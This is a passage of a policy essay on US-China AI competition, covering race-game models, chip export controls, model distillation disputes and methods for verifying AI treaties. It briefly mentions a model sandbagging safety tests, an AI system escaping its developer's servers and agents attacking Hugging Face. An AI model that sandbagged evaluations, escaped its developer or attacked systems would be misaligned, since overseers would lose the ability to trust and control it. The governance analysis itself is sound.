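| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − 50q | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 1 − 75q | 0.25 | −1.25 | −2.75 |
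| It holds back alone | −50q | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 4 − 50q is more than 3, which means q is below 2 per cent. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 1 − 75q is more than −50q, which means q is below 4 per cent.

Below 2 per cent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither side can rely much on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking it.

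When the risk is **between 2 and 4 per cent**, each side does best by matching the other. Jervis compares this kind of situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. At a risk of 3 per cent, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. At 2.5 per cent, it has to see more than a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back.

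**Above 4 per cent**, each side does better by holding back even if the other races. Neither needs a treaty to persuade it.

Nobody knows the real q, so each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and those estimates determine which game the two are playing. If Washington puts the risk at 1 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5 per cent, Washington races and Beijing holds back. Beliefs about the other side's beliefs matter too. A Chinese official who thinks the risk is 3 per cent would like both sides to hold back, but if he is convinced that the Americans put it at 1 per cent, he expects them to race and races too. Trump gave Chinese officials a reason to expect the Americans to race when he called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen.

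The size of the accident matters as much as its probability. If it meant a loss of 500 points, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented and can't be used to predict anything about real AI, but the game suggests what different kinds of diplomacy can achieve. By exchanging evidence about accidents, two governments could change their estimates of the risk and so move from one game to another. If their estimates are in the middle range, reassurance may be enough. If their estimates are low, they would need a way to catch and punish cheating, which depends on verification.

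Cooperation is much harder when each side cares about relative gains. Suppose each side subtracts half of its rival's score from its own. An accident then hurts less, because the rival suffers too, and racing alone looks better, because the rival gets nothing. The limits rise from 2 and 4 per cent to 10 and 20 per cent. If each side subtracted all of its rival's score, the harm from an accident would cancel out and racing would be the better choice at any risk. Two governments that cared enough about staying ahead could therefore race even if they agreed completely about the danger.

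### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

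A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This is because the second team can overtake only by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Suppose the leader's safety is 0.6, its lead 0.3 and the enmity 1. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 per cent chance of success. At that enmity, a win for the leader is worth nothing to the second team, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3. The second team would then have to drop all precautions to overtake, and could gain nothing.

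The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2, a range that makes capability fairly important compared with cutting corners.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

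In this model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer of them. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field can be safer because it is more likely to include a team strong enough to take precautions and still win.

In the model, knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is level with its rival cuts corners to win, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to. This conflicts with diplomats' usual view that openness cures suspicion. But when enmity is low and the teams differ little in skill, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The model deals with information about capability, whereas a rival would learn mainly about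 danger from a report that an AI system had escaped its developer's servers, and knowledge of danger encourages restraint in the two-player game.

The model assumes that there is no treaty, that the first team to finish wins everything, that the losers get no second chance, and that the teams know exactly what risk they are running. Real AI companies overtake one another every few months, and none has yet won a final victory, so they face less pressure than the model assumes.

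### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which gives their aim as limiting China's access to technology for modernizing its military. The restrictions are an example of the security dilemma. Slower Chinese military progress makes Americans feel safer, but losing access to chips gives China a reason to make its own.

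The desire to stay ahead doesn't fully explain why the United States hurried to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang. The American government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

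China wasn't simply racing either. Beijing had restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to push its companies towards Chinese processors, which left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them there (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

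China did not take every chip on offer, which suggests it wanted more than to train the strongest model as soon as possible. Jervis writes that countries dependent on foreign supplies try to make sure the supplies will keep flowing in wartime, and this better explains China's choice. A Chinese planner who expects Washington to change its rules again has good reason to accept slower progress now in exchange for factories nobody can cut off.

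#### The rule of 16 November

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

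The new rule closes that route. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which suggests that Washington wanted to slow the training of advanced models more than Chinese online business.

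The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies operating there can be exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

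Each government described itself as defending an existing arrangement, so the dispute can continue even if neither side wants it. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around restrictions already in force. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 30 November, American departments warned companies that they might face penalties in China for obeying American export controls, and Beijing called this "malicious smearing", India TV reports.

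#### Chips and risk in the same talks

By the time of the 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk, Washington had limited chip sales to China and American investment in Chinese AI, Keaten and Chan report. China has at times raised these restrictions in talks on AI risk, including those in Geneva.

China has reason to link AI safety agreements to American chip controls. If both countries promised not to train models above a certain level while the controls stayed in place, China would be limiting its ambitions and remaining at a disadvantage. Americans can answer that an accident would hurt China too, so China should not expect concessions for helping to prevent one. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they can delay a safety agreement until the two countries agree on chips.

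China does not always link AI safety talks to chip restrictions. After the November rule, its commerce ministry asked to settle the dispute through consultation. In *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, The Straits Times expected the dispute to affect the coming dialogue on AI safety. But Beijing left chips out of its summary of the Shenzhen summit.

### Copying

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer's model gains some of the strong model's ability without the developer paying for all the research behind it. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill theirs to build competing products.

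OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, meaning that DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data might contain some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes, because the accusers hold the account records and the accused hold the training data. The accusers also compete with the Chinese companies and would gain if their own government shut them out.

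The dispute matters for joint limits because easy copying would reduce the value of a lead. In the two-player game, suppose rivals could copy each advance within months, so that racing alone brought 3.2 points instead of 4. Against a rival that held back, racing would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 0.4 per cent instead of 2. Easy copying should therefore make restraint more attractive to the leader, who would otherwise be taking risks for a short advantage. In practice, American companies have tried to stop the copying and keep their advantage.

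Copying models through distillation also makes the people who would have to cooperate distrust each other. Joint safety tests require one side to give the other extensive access to its models, and a laboratory will refuse if it suspects its partner of collecting the models' answers to train its own. A copy may lack some of the original's safeguards, so Americans can argue that distillation spreads dangerous abilities. That argument is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

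### Is there really a race?

Some critics think the race is partly a story people tell to serve their own interests. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America might lose to China if courts stopped its companies from training on copyrighted works. Both sides of the debate over chip exports also cite rivalry with China. Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, while supporters of stricter controls say that selling the chips helps Chinese AI.

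Officials also have their own interests. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blames the November rule on domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, but American sources partly support his account. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government.

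A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows how such a story can distort a decision. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might build, although by his own account two railways would have cost a good deal of money and left Britain no better off.

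The evidence on what China wants is mixed. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no target for building a superhuman system. Some Chinese companies have gone further. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AI with general human-level abilities as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Company bosses may say such things to attract investors and engineers, as their American counterparts do, and published plans reveal little about military programmes.

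The best reply to the critics is that a race doesn't require both sides to have the same goal. In the stag hunt, a government races because it expects the other to, even if that expectation came from a lobbyist. Chinese developers produce models only months behind the American ones, whatever their government's plans are. American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry.

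Companies are racing to build the most powerful system, but there is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, it would give up less by accepting a limit on the most dangerous kinds of training than Washington tends to assume. Washington could test this by proposing such a limit.

### Does a bigger American lead help?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Jervis makes a similar point about states, which can more easily trust others if being cheated would not ruin them. When Americans debated around 1950 whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed largely about how far the country could safely fall behind. Opponents thought its margin was large enough to keep it safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly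 bring catastrophe.

A state that can slow down alone may still be unable to reach an agreement with its rivals. Jervis warns that when a state becomes secure by being stronger than the others, they fear exploitation and arm themselves. A state that is behind also has little reason to sign a limit that would keep it there permanently. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed while only the United States had the bomb, but the superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Satellites also contributed to the later agreement by making it easier to check.

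The American lead in AI is longer in chips than in models. In models it is probably a few months, judging by public releases, though the best internal models may be further ahead. In chips, Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, but he has a motive to say so because he is defending his own restrictions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the H200, the best chip China could buy with a licence, is two generations older than Nvidia's leading chips.

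The United States leads China in AI models by a few months, which leaves little time for caution. An American laboratory that paused for half a year might lose its lead over its Chinese rivals. The American lead in chips is longer and gives Washington more room to slow down, because China would still need computing power to exploit a pause. Washington could also use the chip lead as a bargaining tool, if it is willing to let that lead shrink.

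Export controls can increase both the leader's lead and the enmity between rivals. In the race model, if they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4, so the controls do not make the leader more cautious.

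## Could each side check that the other keeps an agreement?

Governments that think an AI accident is unlikely will hold back only if they can catch each other cheating. Since about 2023, researchers have studied how to detect cheating on AI agreements, and most think governments could learn to check one another's largest data centres. They are much less hopeful about checking weapons, and nobody has shown that the technical tools they propose would withstand a determined state.

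### Five promises

A promise is easier to check if breaking it leaves a physical trace.

| Promise | What the other side would have to find out | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs below a set size | How many advanced chips worked together, and for how long | Best, because chips need buildings and power |
| Test models before release | Whether the developer ran the tests, and on the model it later released | Fair, if the developer cooperates |
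| Protect models from theft | Whether a laboratory's defences work | Poor, because a thorough inspection would also help a thief |
| Keep humans in control of weapons | What software will do in battle | Very poor |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | How a state would give its most secret order | Almost none |

If Chinese officials watched an American laboratory test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, they would still need to know that the model had not done badly on purpose (sandbagging) and that the laboratory later released the same model. Cryptography could help with the second problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a particular model wrote a given answer. It takes about 72 times the usual computing power, so it suits spot checks better than everyday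 use. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model or what else the developer is running.

Limits on AI weapons are harder to verify. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights give off no such signal. A drone that waits for human approval looks just like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

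The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is even harder to check, because how states would order a launch is among their most closely guarded secrets.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assessed which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the five years. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated states' ability to verify an agreement as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

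### What a large training run looks like

President Biden's 2023 order on AI told companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the training runs of the most powerful models of the time at a tenth of that size.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it performs:

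10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 average American homes.

A site like that is hard to hide. It needs a large grid connection and rows of cooling units that satellites can photograph, and its heat shows up on infrared cameras. The chips alone would cost about a billion dollars at $30,000 each, and only a few factories in the world can make them. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

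The footprint shrinks quickly if the assumptions change.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, 90 days, one site | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The same run over a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| The same run over 90 days, divided among ten sites | 3,200 per site | 4.5 MW per site |
| 10^24 operations, 90 days, one site | 320 | 0.45 MW |

A site that draws 4.5 megawatts could be a factory or a large hospital. Dividing a training run among sites makes it less efficient, because the chips constantly exchange data, but Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to do it with little loss. Better training methods would also let developers use smaller sites. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, 4,000 chips could do the work of 32,000 after three years.

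The smallest run in the table could be post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further, for example to reason or use tools. This can make the model much more capable using a fraction of the computing that the original training took. A limit on training runs would therefore do little to restrain someone who started with a copy of a strong model.

Research is even less visible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. A government could count the chips used for training, but a researcher may need very few to test a new idea.

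### What each method detects and reveals

#### Looking from outside

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected country. Those five are using satellites, measuring energy use, studying customs records, tracking large payments and encouraging insiders to talk.

Satellites can find large buildings, and they reveal little to a rival that it couldn't have photographed anyway. The IAEA already uses satellite pictures to plan nuclear inspections. Power data can set an upper limit on how much computing a known site has done. A site that drew 45 megawatts for 90 days with chips like those in the example can't have performed many more than 10^26 operations unless it used the chips more efficiently. But power readings are too coarse to catch small violations, and detailed readings would show a rival when a laboratory runs its biggest experiments.

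Customs and payment records can show that a country has bought more chips than its declared data centres need. They are less useful against a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

Intelligence agencies may find undeclared sites by intercepting messages or recruiting agents. This reveals nothing to the other side unless an agency wants to prove its case, which may require exposing its source. If the agency withholds its evidence to protect the source, other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accusation without proof.

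#### A register of chips

A register would record where each advanced chip goes, from the factory to the data centre, so inspectors would notice if thousands went missing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends one version, called Plan A. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually the United States and China would each be able to stop the chips from running at any time.

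The article responds to critics who fear a surveillance state by comparing the plan to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a dictatorship. The comparison fits the plan's paperwork but is weaker for the off switch, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy.

A rival could also learn from a complete register how much computing power a country has and where it is, and could use the register as a list of targets in wartime. A register would miss some chips, too, because companies sold hundreds of thousands before anyone planned one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, does not cover consumer graphics chips.

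#### Inspectors

Governments could send inspectors to data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but the paper notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

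Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. They also learn how a laboratory connects its machines and who supplies them. Remote video would let them see less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections as relatively established and as invasive mainly during setup.

#### Records kept by chips

Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later studies have built on it. At random moments, each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal the model. The developer would keep a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and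 test whether the declared training could have produced them.

The sample can be small if the run is large. Suppose the 32,000 chips in the example are hidden among 10 million declared ones and the run has already passed the permitted size. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those in the run will have saved at least one within a month. The chance of catching at least one of them by checking 760 chips at random is:

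1 − (1 − 0.0032 × 0.95)^760 ≈ 90 per cent

With 320 chips in the run instead of 32,000, inspectors would have to check about 76,000 for the same chance.

Shavit similarly estimated that catching training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with chips three times as fast, would take 232,000 chip checks a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

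The staffing is therefore manageable, but the fingerprints are harder. A state with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their security features, so inspectors would also have to look for physical damage. Chips also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips.

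#### Records kept outside the chips

Separate devices could record the data that chips exchange, or the power they use, and compare the records with what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which passes through far fewer points than the traffic between chips. The method does not attempt to find data centres hidden from inspectors.

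The British company Amodo Design is working on a way to re-run parts of a data centre's work and compare the results, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The raw records of that work could contain a company's models and its customers' messages, so most proposals would keep them encrypted and let only the result of a check leave the data centre.

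#### People who talk

Employees can report a hidden site or a faked test that sensors may miss. Wasil and colleagues report that the American financial regulator pays informants a share of the penalties it collects, and that three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. Regular interviews with inspectors would let employees talk without having to seek out a foreign official.

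The method depends on how many people know about a violation and how much they fear their government. A secret programme with a few dozen loyal staff might never produce an informant. Informants could also reveal unrelated trade secrets, so an agreement would need to define what they may report.

### How soon could these methods work?

The most detailed technical study is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and describes six layers of verification:

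- security features inside the chips;
- devices that record traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure power and similar signals;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

Papers by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, published in the same month of 2025, agree on much but differ on how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues think the three layers of verification based on people could be ready first, though it is unclear how well they would work. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement on their own and would use them alongside hardware. The disagreement matters because any agreement in the next year or two would have to rely heavily on people.

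They also differ in how optimistic they are about devices outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside chips would take years because owners would have to replace their hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get around both the devices and the chip features until researchers solve a long list of problems. Both groups may be right, because building a device is quicker than showing that a state's best hackers can't fool it.

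Since then, the forecast date for workable verification has not moved much closer. In April 2026, Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, still expected a robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published that November, describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing further testing. It was written by American, Chinese and European specialists, including Lu Chuanying of China, who in early 2025 had doubted that current AI methods would lead to human-level AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

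A complete halt would be easier to check than a limit, because an idle data centre uses very little power. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would make an agreement harder to break, and each side would give up less to keep it because data centres could reopen for permitted work.

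### Inspection and secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. This disagreement helped keep a ban on underground tests out of that year's treaty. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses the dispute to introduce work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that an agreement needs enough openness for each side to see that the other complies. If that much openness also exposes weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war, no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

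AI data centres make this problem worse because the same building may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI analysis increases the danger, according to the article, because a rival could combine years of harmless-looking records with satellite pictures and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's plans. A government therefore has to consider what its rival could learn from current records once analysis software improves.

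The best technical answer is to automate the inspection. Under one scheme by Harack and colleagues, a developer's machines would produce codes that could confirm which data and programs they had used without revealing them. The developer would later bring the originals to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both governments. There, a program that both governments had examined would check that the originals matched the codes and followed the agreement's rules, and only the result would leave. The inspecting side could also keep its test questions secret, so the developer couldn't train a model to pass them.

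Parts of the checking process already work. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown that organizations can examine a program together and run it on each other's private data without seeing the data. They used confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that it wasn't designed to resist attacks by the United States or China.

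Each government would also have to trust the equipment. Nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, and the companies that make such chips are American, Taiwanese or Chinese. Simpler devices would be easier to trust because the two sides could make them together in older factories. China already has a reason to be suspicious, because American lawmakers have proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Nvidia was criticised in China in 2025 after that proposal, and Free Times reports that Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology persists.

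*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying out verification methods on American export controls before using them to check an international agreement. This would show engineers what works, but Chinese companies would first encounter verification as a way of enforcing restrictions against them. A joint trial on a few American and Chinese data centres doing ordinary commercial work would be a better introduction, because both sides would be inspected and neither would have much to hide.

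### Promises that need little checking

Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with confidence-building measures. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines some security agreements that had monitoring bodies and others that relied on voluntary compliance. If the United States promises to warn China about a runaway AI system and doesn't, China is no worse off than without the promise, unless it took the silence as proof that nothing was wrong. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected needs no inspectors either, because the recipient can check a method by trying it.

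The dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would include consultation and review after each incident. Officials could then compare one government's report with what its rival had seen on the rival's own networks. This would catch some omissions without an inspection, but only for incidents that crossed a border.

War on the Rocks considers a more ambitious measure: each side would declare its large training runs in advance but could make them as big as it liked. This would still need monitoring, but an undetected run would do less harm than under a cap, because the other side would not have been limiting its own runs. The side that is ahead would accept the measure only if it didn't expect a small lead to become permanent.

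Even a simple warning depends on what companies tell their government. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. If Washington failed to warn Beijing about an incident, Beijing couldn't tell whether the US government was hiding it or the company had never reported it.

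## Why did governments give the subject so little attention, and what changed in 2026?

Rivalry and weak verification help explain why the United States and China have not agreed on any limits for AI, but not why the two governments went 28 months without an official meeting on it. They could have met without inspectors and without either side giving up its lead. Both obstacles also remained when the talks resumed in September 2026. In April, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Three days before the New York meeting, the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Other factors must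 therefore have kept AI off the agenda in 2025 and changed in 2026.

### Too few people who know the subject

Officials can't negotiate a threshold for dangerous AI until they know what current models can do and how to test new ones. The experts who could tell them can earn far more at an AI laboratory. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that this pay gap made such experts hard to recruit, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

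The American testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British budget is almost six times the American one, apparently because the article also counts a temporary loan that raises the American total to about $15 million.

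The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the news on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The head of the centre's parent agency was still filling in as director in November.

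American diplomacy has also lost experienced people. The Senior Foreign Service, whose members rank with generals, shrank from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. Trump also cut the National Security Council, whose technology staff had helped lead the Geneva talks. Business Standard's *Hollowed-out US State Dept strains diplomacy, struggles to manage Iran war* describes a small circle around the president making decisions without the analysis the council used to provide. The State Department denies that the cuts have done any harm. The article is about the Middle East, so it is stronger evidence about American diplomacy in general than about AI.

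Changes of government make the shortage worse. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Trump took office 65 days after the Lima statement, which left no time to build a routine that could survive the handover.

None of these shortages had eased by September 2026, yet the talks resumed, so lack of staff can't be the main reason there were no talks in 2025. It better explains why the talks have produced so little. Two presidents can agree on their own to set up an incident channel, but they need experts to define what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need its own technical staff.

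### What only the companies know

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that build it, on terms those companies set. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators but can limit their access or stop using them. No law obliges the laboratories to listen to the American testing centre. Researchers also have no standard way of checking how safely an AI agent behaves in the real world, even in a task as simple as booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out that older tests checked only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

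The US government doesn't always use the information it has. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. The department's testing centre seems to have examined one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence. The decision came out of a contest between people with access to Trump, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models.

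A government that depends on companies for information tends to notice a danger when a company announces it. Washington became alarmed about Mythos after Anthropic chose to restrict access to the model because of its hacking abilities. A less cautious developer might have released a similar model without comment, or used it only internally, and the two presidents would have had less reason to discuss AI in May.

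### Agendas filled by other things

American and Chinese leaders meet for a few hours at a time, and their officials prepare first for issues with deadlines, which AI safety lacks. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, and negotiators spent most of that year bringing them down. Taiwan also takes up time, because Chinese leaders call it the most sensitive issue between the two countries.

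Even the September 2026 talks, the first to include AI since Geneva, were mainly about trade. The tariff truce, then due to expire on 10 November, was at the top of the agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Americans also wanted China to supply more rare-earth magnets, which carmakers need. If the truce had lapsed, importers would have felt it within weeks, whereas nobody would have noticed the lack of a common definition of an AI incident until the first serious one happened.

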